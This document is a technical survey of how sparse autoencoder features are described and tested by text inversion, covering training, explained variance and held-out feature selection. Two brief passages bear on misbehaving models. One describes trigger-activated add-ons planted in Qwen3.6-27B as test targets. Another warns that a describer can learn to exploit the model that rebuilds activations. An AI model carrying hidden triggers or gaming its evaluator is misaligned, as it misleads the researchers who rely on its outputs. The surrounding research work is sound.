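# Evaluating natural-language descriptions of sparse autoencoder features by text inversion

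## Features, descriptions and text inversion

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a language model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers call each unit of an SAE a feature. Many features respond to one recognisable kind of text, such as idioms. To use a feature, people need a description, which states in words what the feature responds to. Large SAEs have too many features for people to describe by hand. For example, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. Language models therefore write most descriptions, and many of these are wrong or incomplete.

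Text inversion checks how well a feature has been understood. Features normally fire in response to text given to a language model. Text inversion works backwards from a feature, or from its description, to new text that should make the feature fire. Running this text through the language model under study, called the subject model, shows whether the feature fires.

### The residual stream and its directions

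A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the standard design for such models, carries one vector (a long list of numbers) for each token from layer to layer. This vector is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds its output to it. Part of what a layer adds comes from other tokens, because its attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones. For example, the vector at "stop" can contain information about the "don't" before it.

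The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. In Qwen3.6-27B, the subject model in much of the evidence on text inversion, it has 5,120. A single entry has no special status: one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights of every layer to match, and get a model that behaves identically. Interpretability researchers look for meaning in directions instead, each of which is a particular mix of all the entries. They usually compare two vectors by cosine similarity:

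cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator divides out their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Two random directions in 5,120 dimensions nearly always have a cosine within three or four hundredths of zero. Real activations, however, share a common component that affects the cosine even between unrelated texts, so some experiments subtract the average activation first.

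### From neurons to features

Although the neuron is the obvious unit to describe, many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short description fits them. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, define a neuron as one of the intermediate dimensions in a layer's feed-forward part, and count it as firing when its value is positive. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

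One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to compress five artificial features into two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was active only rarely, the network stored extra ones along overlapping directions. Because of the overlap, one active feature looks like a faint activation of its neighbours, but this causes little error if neighbours seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain how far this carries over to large models.

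Superposition may also not be the only cause of mixed neurons, which fire for more than one kind of input. Bricken and colleagues describe a single on–off neuron and four equally common inputs that never occur together, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one input, the average prediction error (cross-entropy) is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two, the error falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the mixed neuron, even without superposition.

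An SAE looks for cleaner units by learning its own set of directions, usually many more than the activation has entries. For an activation x, Bricken and colleagues write

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, where fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Here b is a fixed offset, cᵢ is feature i's bias, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector wᵢ is the feature's encoder direction. The better x lines up with wᵢ, the larger the feature's activation, fᵢ(x). The vector dᵢ is the feature's decoder direction, which the SAE adds to its reconstruction of x in proportion to the activation. The two directions need not be equal. Gao and colleagues initialize the encoder as a copy of the decoder, but training can then move them apart. Training also pushes most activations to zero, so only a few dozen features help reconstruct any one token.

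Researchers often require more than a positive value before they count a feature as firing. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, use an activation threshold of about 1.6, a value that comes out of the SAE's own training. They write the activation in terms of the cosine between the encoder direction w and the residual vector h. With τ for the threshold and c for the bias, their formula implies that a feature fires when

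cos(w, h) > (τ − c) / (‖w‖ ‖h‖)

The cosine a text must reach to activate a feature depends on the feature's bias and the lengths of both vectors, so a text can align fairly well with the feature's direction and still not activate it.

It is an open question whether features are real parts of a model or only a convenient way to describe it, and Bricken and colleagues take no side. Descriptions can be right or wrong either way, because an SAE feature is a fixed function of text once training ends. Anyone with the model can check a statement about when the feature fires.

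### How language models write descriptions

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) describe a now common procedure in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They ran SAEs over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each feature fired. For each feature, they took 40 passages of 32 tokens, marked the tokens on which the feature fired, noted how strongly it fired, and asked a second language model what the passages had in common. EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, gives an example in which the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". Most readers would answer "idioms", and a language model answers in much the same way.

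The description depends on which passages are chosen. Paulo and colleagues found that the strongest passages alone tend to give a crisp description that misses the feature's weaker activations, while an even sample across all strengths can give one too vague to be useful. The corpus also matters, because the procedure can't describe a feature that never fires in it. In an SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on the model Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features never fired in the 10 million tokens, compared with only 1% on a corpus closer to the SAE's training data.

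Some features also have no simple pattern in the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues report a feature that makes the subject model produce words related to reputation. This effect is easy to describe, but the passages that activate the feature have no equally clear pattern in common. Descriptions of what activates a feature leave out such effects on the model's output.

In an example from EleutherAI, a feature fires on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". Two plausible descriptions are "the word 'stop'", which is too broad, and "the word 'stop' after 'don't'", which is too narrow. Suppose a test set has 100 passages containing "stop", and the word follows "don't" in 12 of them and "won't" in 8. The broad description matches all 100 passages, including the 20 on which the feature fires, so its recall is 100% but its precision is 20%. The narrow description matches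 only the 12 passages where "stop" follows "don't", so its precision is 100% but its recall is 60%.

The example comes from a real neuron. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, credit Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that automatic descriptions were too broad. Gao and colleagues later reported that a description covering every "stop" got a high score on the test then in use. In that test, a language model predicted the activation at each token from the description, and the score was the correlation between predicted and true activations. Random text rarely contains "stop", so an over-broad description leads to few wrong predictions. Gao and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as SAEs grow and their features become more specific.

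### Inverting a direction and inverting a description

Text inversion comes in two forms, which differ in what the generating model receives.

In inversion from a direction, the generating model, called an inverter, receives the feature's vector without a description. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained an inverter on Qwen3.6-27B by rewarding it for text whose activations have a high cosine with the given direction. They call it a maximally-activating example metamodel (MAEM). For the "stop" feature, a successful inverter would write something like "please don't stop now". This text is an exemplar, which is an instance of what activates the feature rather than a statement of the rule behind it.

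In inversion from a description, an ordinary language model writes passages to match the description. EleutherAI calls this generation scoring. Its researchers asked for ten passages per description for 300 features of a GPT-2 SAE. A significant fraction of the descriptions did not yield text that activated the feature. The researchers could not tell how often this happened because the description was poor and how often because the writing model was too weak to follow it.

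The check is the same in both cases. The experimenter runs the finished text through the unmodified subject model, computes the feature's activation at each token and compares the highest value with the threshold. The method's main attraction is that no judge has to decide whether the text seems relevant, so a fluent and plausible text fails if it does not activate the feature.

Passing a text inversion test is weaker evidence than failing one, and the test is better at detecting descriptions that are too broad than ones that are too narrow. If a feature fires on "don't stop" and "won't stop" but not on "bus stop", the description "the word 'stop'" is too broad. A writer given that description might reveal the problem by producing "the bus stop was empty", which doesn't activate the feature. But the description would pass if the writer happened to write "don't stop" every time. The description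 "the phrase 'don't stop'" is too narrow, yet it would do well with any competent writer, because every "don't stop" activates the feature and nothing prompts the writer to try "won't stop".

### Firing, prediction and restoration

Three questions are easy to run together here, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

Text generated by De Schamphelaere and colleagues' inverter activated 89% of 512 features held out of training, with eight texts per feature. This result comes from a single preprint and from one layer of one subject model.

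Testing whether a description predicts when a feature fires requires text that wasn't written to fit the description, including passages on which the feature doesn't fire. In detection, for example, a judge uses the description to pick out the activating passages from a mixed set. De Schamphelaere and colleagues had a language model write descriptions from their inverter's exemplars. A judge using these descriptions accepted only 38% of the new passages on which the feature fired, compared with 71% using descriptions written from corpus passages. An inverter can find a reliable way to fire a feature and still show only a small part of what fires it. If a feature fires on both "don't" and "won't", a hundred variations on "don't stop" would not suggest "won't".

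Text inversion tests whether a description holds enough information to restore the feature's vector. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a pair of models for this purpose. One turns an activation into words, the other turns the words back into an activation, and training rewards the pair when the result is close to the original. A description that predicts when a feature responds may not hold enough information for this. "The word 'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" would predict the example feature perfectly, but a second model would still have to produce 5,120 numbers from that phrase, and many nearby directions may respond to much the same text. The model that rebuilds the activation is also trained, and De Schamphelaere and colleagues warn that the model writing the words can learn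 to exploit it. Words that work well between the two models may then mislead a human reader.

### Earlier work

Researchers first generated inputs to fit a unit in image models, using activation maximisation, in which a program searches for the picture that makes a chosen neuron respond most strongly. De Schamphelaere and colleagues cite Nguyen and colleagues, who had a neural network produce such pictures in 2016, as an early forerunner of their own method. Work on describing language-model neurons in words grew quickly from May 2023, when Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write and score a description for every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Feldhus and Kopf note that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or better on a scale from 0 to 1. Bricken and colleagues published their SAE features that October, and researchers soon applied the same description methods to features. Inversion of language-model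 activations followed in 2024 with InversionView, in which Huang and colleagues trained a decoder to recover the text behind an activation. Natural language autoencoders and MAEMs both date from 2026.

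## Training the sparse autoencoder and measuring its explained variance

Training the SAE determines which features exist to be tested, how each one responds to text and where the activation threshold lies.

### A single training step

Researchers run the frozen subject model over a large body of text, record the residual stream after one layer, and treat each token's vector as one training example. Gao and colleagues chose a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 because they expected late layers to contain many features without being specialised for predicting the next token.

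Training then proceeds in batches, often of 4,096 vectors. For each vector x in the batch:

1. The encoder applies the ReLU formula given earlier, which yields a preliminary response uᵢ for every feature i.
2. A sparsity rule sets most of these responses to zero. The ones that remain are the activations fᵢ.
3. The decoder combines the directions of the active features into the reconstruction, x̂.
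4. The squared error ‖x − x̂‖² measures how far the reconstruction is from the original.

Gradient descent then adjusts the encoder, decoder and biases slightly to reduce the average error over the batch. The whole procedure repeats with new text, typically hundreds of thousands of times.

An SAE has many more features than its input has dimensions, so without a sparsity limit it could copy every vector exactly, using directions unrelated to anything in the text. With a limit of a few dozen active features, it reconstructs well only if its directions match combinations that recur.

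### Choosing which features stay active

Early SAEs, including the one that Bricken and colleagues trained, used an L1 penalty, which adds λ Σᵢ fᵢ to the loss. This reduces the number of active features, but it also penalises large activations, so the SAE learns activations smaller than the best reconstruction needs. Gao and colleagues demonstrated this by fixing the set of active features and optimising only their values. The values tended to rise in SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, but not in TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty and keep only the k largest responses for each token. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each feature and penalises the number of active features, whatever the size of their activations. A count has no useful gradient, so training uses an approximate one. Researchers also can't set the number of active features directly, so they try several penalty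 strengths and pick the result closest to their target.

TopK has a different drawback. It gives every token exactly k features, however much information the token's vector contains. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes this rule. For a batch of n tokens, BatchTopK pools all the responses, keeps the n × k largest and sets the rest to zero. The average is still k features per token, but individual tokens can have more or fewer.

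Suppose a batch has two tokens, the SAE has four features, and k is 2. The responses are 9, 7, 6 and 1 for the first token and 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the second. TopK keeps 9 and 7 for the first token and 3 and 2 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest responses overall, which are 9, 7, 6 and 3, so the first token gets three features and the second gets one. *Priors in Time* (2025) explains the difference mathematically. TopK in effect penalizes active features at a separate rate for each token, whereas BatchTopK uses one rate for the whole batch.

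Bussmann and colleagues found that the number of active features varied widely between tokens, with some tokens activating a single feature and others more than 80. Many of the tokens with very few active features were the marker that opens each text, which carries almost no information. With an average of 32 active features per token, BatchTopK reconstructed the activations of GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B more accurately than TopK did. Bussmann and colleagues did not test whether people or language models could interpret the features, but expected them to be about as interpretable as TopK features.

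If BatchTopK were still used after training, a feature's response to a text would depend on the other texts in the batch, so the result of a text inversion test could vary for the same text. In the example, BatchTopK keeps the second token's response of 3 because the first token has only three strong responses. If the first token's last response were 4 instead of 1, BatchTopK would drop the 3, even though the second token had not changed.

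Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the batch rule with a threshold θ once training ends. In each batch they note the smallest activation that survived, which is 3 in the example, and they average this value over many batches. The final SAE uses

fᵢ = uᵢ if uᵢ > θ, and 0 otherwise.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues compute the threshold as a running average, starting at training step 1,000. At each step, the old average has a weight of 0.999 and the new batch a weight of 0.001, so the threshold reflects roughly the last thousand batches.

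All features share the same threshold, unlike in a JumpReLU SAE. The threshold is an average of cut-offs that varied between training batches, so a response just above it would have been kept in some batches but not in others. Whether a weak response counts as "firing" is therefore somewhat arbitrary, although the criterion is clear and repeatable.

### Dead features

Some features stop firing during training. A feature whose response is too small for selection adds nothing to the reconstruction, so it gets no gradient from the reconstruction error and may never fire again. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died this way without countermeasures. They also cite an earlier SAE by Templeton and colleagues in which only 12 million of 34 million features were alive.

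Their main remedy, together with starting the encoder as a copy of the decoder, is an auxiliary loss. The SAE first makes its normal reconstruction, which leaves an error e = x − x̂. The dead features with the strongest responses then produce their own reconstruction ê of that error, and the full loss becomes

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α ‖e − ê‖²

The weight α is usually 1/32, and Bussmann and colleagues give 512 as the usual number of dead features used. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) explains that the second term gives dead features a gradient again. The term also pulls them towards whatever the live features fail to capture. With both remedies, 7% of the 16 million features in Gao and colleagues' SAE ended up dead.

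The threshold for calling a feature dead is a convention. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens. The Alignment Forum post *BatchTopK* describes a training run that applied the auxiliary loss to features that had not fired for five batches of 4,096 tokens, or about 20,000 tokens. A feature that fires once in 100,000 tokens would usually count as dead under the 20,000-token threshold but not under the 10-million-token one.

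The auxiliary loss also does little for features that are merely rare. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that it applies only to features that qualify as dead, and adds a similar loss for features that fire too seldom. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with artificial activations, found that the number of dead features in BatchTopK SAEs rose when the average number of active features was as low as 15, even with the auxiliary loss. Most of these features still fired occasionally, but at gaps longer than the window. Such features are hard to study by any method because so little text shows what they respond to.

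### Calculating explained variance

A raw squared error is hard to interpret, because it depends on how large and how varied the activations are. Researchers therefore compare it with the error of a trivial method that ignores the input and always returns the average activation x̄:

explained variance = 1 − (Σ ‖x − x̂‖²) / (Σ ‖x − x̄‖²)

Both sums run over all tokens in the test text. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and any reconstruction worse than that scores below 0.

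An SAE might reconstruct three invented activations, (3, 0), (0, 3) and (3, 3), as (2, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 2). Each reconstruction is off by 1 in a single entry, so the squared errors add up to 3. The average of the activations is (2, 2), and their squared distances from it are 5, 5 and 2, which add up to 12. The explained variance is therefore 1 − 3/12 = 0.75.

A different SAE could get the same score of 0.75 with less even errors. If it returned (3, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), the squared errors would be 0, 1 and 2, which again add up to 3. This SAE reconstructs the first activation perfectly, but for the third it returns only the average, which captures nothing specific to that token.

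Comparisons are also limited because the denominator, the variance of the activations, differs between models and layers, so the same explained variance can correspond to different amounts of error. In *qwen3.6-27b-nla-rl*, the model card for an NLA on Qwen3.6-27B, ceselder warns users to compare such scores only within one model and layer.

### The dictionary for layer 42 of Qwen3.6-27B

De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE on the residual stream after layer 42 of Qwen3.6-27B and later tried to activate its features with generated text. The SAE has 131,072 features, or 25.6 for each of the 5,120 input dimensions.

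With k set to 64, an average training token activates about 0.05% of the features. If all features fired equally often, each would fire once every 2,048 tokens. In practice, many fire much less often and a few much more often.

The training text came from Ultra-FineWeb, a filtered collection of English web pages. De Schamphelaere and colleagues held out the first 100,000 documents for evaluation. They report about 1 billion training tokens, but their stated 239,292 steps of 4,096 tokens come to about 980 million, so the exact count is uncertain by 2%. The auxiliary loss had the standard weight of 1/32 and used up to 2,560 dead features at a time, which is half the input dimension.

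The threshold settled at 1.5846. This number has no meaning outside this SAE, because it depends on the scale of the activations and of the encoder's weights.

On held-out text, the SAE reached an explained variance of 0.704, so its reconstructions miss 29.6% of the variance. Because variance averages squared distances, the typical error vector is √0.296 ≈ 0.54 times as long as the typical distance between an activation and the average activation.

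More training text helped only slightly. A predecessor with the same settings, trained on 250 million tokens, had an explained variance of 0.6925 and a threshold of 1.654. Training on four times as much text reduced the unexplained share from 30.75% to 29.6%. Only about 22 of the predecessor's features (0.017%) were dead, too few to be a serious problem. A much larger dictionary of 2 million features, trained on the same layer, had an explained variance of 0.711.

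### What explained variance leaves out

Explained variance weights every part of an activation by its size, but the subject model may depend heavily on small parts. A more direct check is to replace the activation with its reconstruction, run the rest of the subject model, and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. The two measures can disagree. On Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK always reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU, but with 32 or 64 active features per token it did not beat JumpReLU at preserving the model's predictions.

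Even the prediction measure depends on the baseline. When Gao and colleagues put their largest SAE's reconstructions into GPT-4, the model predicted about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on an older measure, which assigns 0% to a model whose activations at this layer have all been set to zero. Such a model predicts so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well on this measure.

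Explained variance also does not measure whether the features are meaningful. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an SAE has infinitely many features and activates only one per token. It could assign a separate direction to every possible activation and reconstruct them all perfectly without finding any structure they share. A practical SAE can't do this, but its reconstruction can still improve without its features becoming clearer. Raising k improves reconstruction, but in Gao and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 Small, it also made the features harder to capture with simple rules about tokens. Up to a point, however, it made single features better at identifying known categories such as sentiment.

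According to its model card, *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k50*, an SAE for layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, has 50 active features per token, an explained variance of about 0.77 and a fuzzing score of 0.799. In fuzzing, a judge uses a feature's description to decide whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. A second SAE for the same layer, *sae_qwen3_8b_L24_d65k_k80*, has 80 active features per token and a higher explained variance, about 0.804, but a slightly lower fuzzing score, 0.786. These figures are unreviewed and the gap in fuzzing is small, so they show only that better reconstruction did not bring better descriptions in this case.

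Even when an SAE reconstructs well, a feature in it may respond to several unrelated things. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) say in *SAGE* that many SAE features activate on several distinct patterns, which a single short description tends to miss. Gao and colleagues likewise reported that for a large fraction of features in their own SAEs, especially those for GPT-4, a random sample of activations did not yet fit a single meaning well enough.

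### Whether good reconstruction implies meaningful features

Nobody knows what the "true" features of a language model are, so researchers can't check directly whether an SAE has found them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore built artificial activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them to make each activation. They then trained four kinds of SAE with the correct dictionary size and number of active features, and checked whether the decoder directions matched the original directions.

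In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four kinds of SAE reached an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which organises features in nested groups) recovered only 7–9%. Almost all the features the SAEs found were the most common ones.

The difference was larger in a simpler version where every feature was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK's dictionary had a close match (cosine above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200 true features, even though its explained variance was about 0.67. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a strict limit on active features for each token allows fewer solutions that reconstruct well with the wrong directions.

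This result is worrying for the Qwen dictionary, which uses BatchTopK and has a similar explained variance. The comparison is loose, however. Twenty active features in 100 dimensions overlap a great deal, so they are hard to separate. The problem is much easier if a Qwen activation contains something like 64 active features in 5,120 dimensions, but the true number is unknown. Real features are also unlikely to be independent random directions. The experiment does show that a dictionary can reach an explained variance of 0.7 while missing most of the features, and that rare features are the most likely to be missed.

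Korznikov and colleagues then used real activations, mainly from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, to compare fully trained SAEs with partly random ones. One version kept its random decoder directions fixed during training, and another kept its random encoder directions fixed. In a third, called Soft-Frozen, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

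They scored these SAEs on four measures that earlier work, including the benchmark SAEBench, had treated as signs of meaningful features. The partly random SAEs came close to the trained ones on most of them:

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Identifying known concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
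| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures can't be used to establish that an SAE has learned a meaningful decomposition. This seems right, but the table makes the SAEs look more alike than they are. A fall in explained variance from 0.85 to 0.79 means 40% more unexplained variance. The Soft-Frozen SAE, which matched the trained one on descriptions, is also far from random. A direction can have a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point, whereas two random directions in a space of this size rarely have a cosine as high as 0.1. Training could therefore still move each feature substantially towards a useful direction.

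Which part of the SAE is random also matters, because a feature's description is about what activates it, and that depends on the encoder. An SAE with a random decoder still learns its encoder, so its features may respond to coherent kinds of text. Good descriptions of these features would be correct, even though the features add arbitrary directions to the reconstruction. A random encoder is the harder test for description scores, because training adjusts only each feature's threshold and not the direction that detects it.

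Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the subject model instead of the SAE. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, made versions of each with random weights, and trained ordinary TopK SAEs on the activations. A language model then described 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

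In the largest model, the description scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared. Description scores then fell to about chance. The fuzzing test can therefore detect a complete absence of pattern, but it often fails to distinguish what a model has learned from patterns already in the text.

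Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure may come from language. Most words and concepts are rare, so text is already sparse, and a random network may preserve much of that sparseness as it transforms the input. An SAE could then find a feature for "stop" in a network that has not learned what the word means.

Some results, however, do distinguish trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues note that Bricken and colleagues' description scores separated the two when the models had only one layer. In Heap and colleagues' own smallest models, the random versions also tended to score lower. They also cite work on chess-playing models, in which SAEs recovered considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Their explanation is that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, are not necessarily rare in the way words are,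 so a random network can't capture them simply by preserving its input.

One measure did distinguish the large trained models from the random ones. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In random models, features at every depth tended to fire on only one or a few tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if features there respond to more abstract properties of the text.

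This matters for text inversion because a feature that fires on a single token is easy to describe and to activate. The description "the word 'stop'" would be accurate, and any text containing the word would activate the feature, whether or not the subject model had learned anything. A high success rate is more informative when the tested features depend on context, such as a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't".

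## Choosing held-out features as targets

The success rate in a text inversion test depends heavily on which features the test includes. An inverter is trained on examples that pair a feature's direction with text that activates it, so testing it on the same features would partly measure memorization. A fair test uses held-out features, whose directions and activating texts were excluded from training.

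### Splitting by feature and by document

Researchers have to set aside whole features for testing, including both of each feature's directions and the passages that go with them. Setting aside only documents, as machine-learning researchers usually do, isn't enough. Suppose an inverter has trained on the feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", using passages from a thousand web pages. New pages would not make this feature a fair target, because the inverter has already seen its direction next to text that activates it.

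De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained their inverter on a dictionary of 2,097,152 features, which they split once:

| Use | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training, in which the inverter learns to reproduce activating passages | 1,847,152 | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning, in which it gets a reward for its own text | 150,000 | 7% |
| Evaluation | 100,000 | 5% |

For each feature in the two training groups, they collected up to three of the passages that activated it most strongly. They kept a passage only if it still activated the feature when the subject model processed it without the surrounding text.

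Researchers also need fresh documents, for example to test whether a description predicts where a feature fires. De Schamphelaere and colleagues held out 100,000 documents when training the SAEs. The inverter was not trained on these documents either, and a later check of document numbers found no overlap.

Different documents can still contain the same text. In a separate test on ordinary activations, De Schamphelaere and colleagues dropped any target whose passage shared more than 5% of its seven-token sequences with the training text, which left 486 of 512 targets. Overlap was far more common in files written in Isabelle, a language for computer-checked proofs. For 38% of the Isabelle targets, the exact passage also occurred in the comparison corpus, even though the targets came from different files.

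The same passage can also appear in both the training and held-out data when the split is by feature. Each token activates several dozen features, so a passage that strongly activates a held-out feature may also be a top passage for a training feature. The inverter would then have already learned to write that passage, though for a different direction. De Schamphelaere and colleagues do not report removing such passages.

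### Four levels of novelty

The easiest case is a new feature from an SAE that the inverter trained on. Success shows that the inverter has done more than memorize pairs of directions and texts, but its skill may be specific to that SAE. Many studies test at this level. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a describer, a model that writes a description from a feature's direction, and tested it on unseen features of the same SAEs.

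Success on a new dictionary at the same layer shows that the inverter does not depend on one SAE's set of directions. The 89% success rate reported earlier is evidence of this, because the 512 test features came from the SAE with 131,072 features and the inverter trained only on the larger dictionary.

The same inverter did much worse on held-out features of its own training dictionary than on features of a new dictionary, even though a new dictionary should be harder. With eight texts per feature, it activated the held-out features only about 46% of the time. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suggest that features in the larger training dictionary are narrower and therefore harder to activate, but they did not test this.

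*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern with a describer for the model Gemma 3 27B. A judge found that its descriptions agreed with existing ones for 52% of held-out features from the training dictionary, which had about 262,000 features, and for 64% of features from an unseen dictionary with about 65,000. The unseen dictionary did not score higher on every test set, but dictionary size can matter more than whether the describer has seen the dictionary. A fair comparison between these two levels needs dictionaries of the same size.

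Success at a layer the inverter was not trained on would show that it can read directions from elsewhere in the model. The test must use the same trained inverter at both layers. Meng and colleagues trained separate describers for four layers in each of three models, which shows that their method can be repeated but not that a trained describer transfers between layers.

There is only indirect evidence of such transfer. De Schamphelaere and colleagues fitted Qwen3.6-27B with 32 small add-ons, each of which made it write certain words after an unrelated trigger, such as "rage, hate, destroy" after "Norway". They gave the inverter the change that each add-on caused in the residual stream. At layer 42, where the inverter had trained, 89% of its texts contained at least one of the expected words, compared with 73% at layers 50 and 62. However, the add-ons act at layer 42, and later layers only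 add to the residual stream, so the vectors at layers 50 and 62 may still contain much of the same direction. A stronger test would use features from an SAE trained on another layer.

Transfer to another model would suggest that the two models organise information similarly enough to share an inverter. Their residual streams usually differ in size and in what each direction means, so the researcher must translate between them. Meng and colleagues ran the same text through a small and a large Gemma 3 model and trained an adapter, a linear map from the small model's activations to the large model's. The large model's describer could then describe features of the small model.

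On a 4-billion-parameter model, the borrowed describer's descriptions agreed with existing ones for 33% of features, compared with 38% for a describer trained on that model. On a 1-billion-parameter model, both scored about 18%. These models belong to one family and share a tokenizer, so transfer between unrelated models could be much harder. De Schamphelaere and colleagues used only one subject model and left transfer to other architectures as an open question.

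### Near-duplicate features

Holding out a feature achieves little if the training set contains a near-copy of it. For example, a large dictionary might have one feature for "stop" after "don't" and another for "stop" after "won't". An inverter trained on one could activate the other by writing almost the same text.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, measured how much of a describer's success such similarities could explain. They held out 1,550 features of Llama-3.1-8B, 50 from each layer. For each held-out feature, a baseline reused the description of the training feature with the most similar direction. A language model rated how closely each description matched the existing one, from 0 to 100. The baseline scored 58.5 and the trained describer scored 76.2.

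Reusing a neighbour's description therefore achieved more than three-quarters of the describer's score. Some of this may be partial credit for loosely related descriptions, but it is hard to know how much without a score for randomly chosen descriptions. Li and colleagues also found that a describer trained on 0.8% of the data did about as well as the baseline with all of it. A describer with so few examples would seldom have seen a close neighbour of a test feature, so this is good evidence that it did more than copy.

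Li et al. measured possible leakage but left the near-duplicates in their test set. Meng et al. and De Schamphelaere et al. kept training and test features separate but reported no check for near-duplicates between them. The missing check is a serious gap in the evidence for the 89% success rate, because many test features could have a close match in training. Both Qwen dictionaries come from the same layer and the same web corpus, and the training dictionary has 16 times as many features as the test dictionary.

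Researchers could check this directly by finding the most similar training feature for each test feature and running that neighbour's top-activating passages through the subject model. If these passages often activated the test feature, the inverter could have succeeded by imitating them. Researchers could also report success separately for test features with and without a close neighbour.

Cosine similarity alone may miss some duplicates. Meng and colleagues report two features that their describer labelled "lessons learned" and "lessons", whose decoder directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.09. Comparing the passages that activate each feature would help find such pairs. Another solution is to group similar features and keep each group on one side of the split. De Schamphelaere and colleagues held out whole groups in a side experiment on features that their inverter had failed to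 activate, but not in their main test.

Test features can also influence the results when researchers use them to choose between versions of a model. Meng and colleagues chose the best version of each adapter by its score on 200 test features, so its reported score on those features is probably a little too high. The adapter results above come from one of their two larger test sets, neither of which they used for this choice.

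### How sampling changes the result

De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested one inverter on two samples of about 2,000 features from the 131,072-feature SAE, using the same threshold for both. With eight texts per feature, the inverter failed to activate 11.6% of the features in a uniform sample and 34.1% in a sample weighted towards rare features. The rates differ because the inverter fails mostly on rare features.

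Suppose an inverter misses 45% of rare features and 3% of all others. The overall miss rate is 0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 3% = 11.4% if 20% of the sampled features are rare, and 32.4% if 70% are.

The uniform sample estimates how often the inverter would fail on a randomly chosen feature. The weighted sample is useful for studying failures because it contains more of them, but its overall failure rate does not estimate the rate for the whole SAE. Researchers could also weight features by how often they fire to estimate success on the features active at a typical token, but this would make the inverter look better by favouring common features.

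Another method is to rank features by activation density, divide them into four equal groups and draw the same number from each. De Schamphelaere and colleagues chose their 512 test features this way, with 128 from each quartile. Rare features get no extra weight, because each quartile contains a quarter of the features. The inverter missed about 11% of this set, almost the same share as in the uniform sample. The method gives each quartile enough features for a separate result. However, quartiles differ between dictionaries, so a feature in the rarest quartile of one SAE might be in a higher quartile of another.

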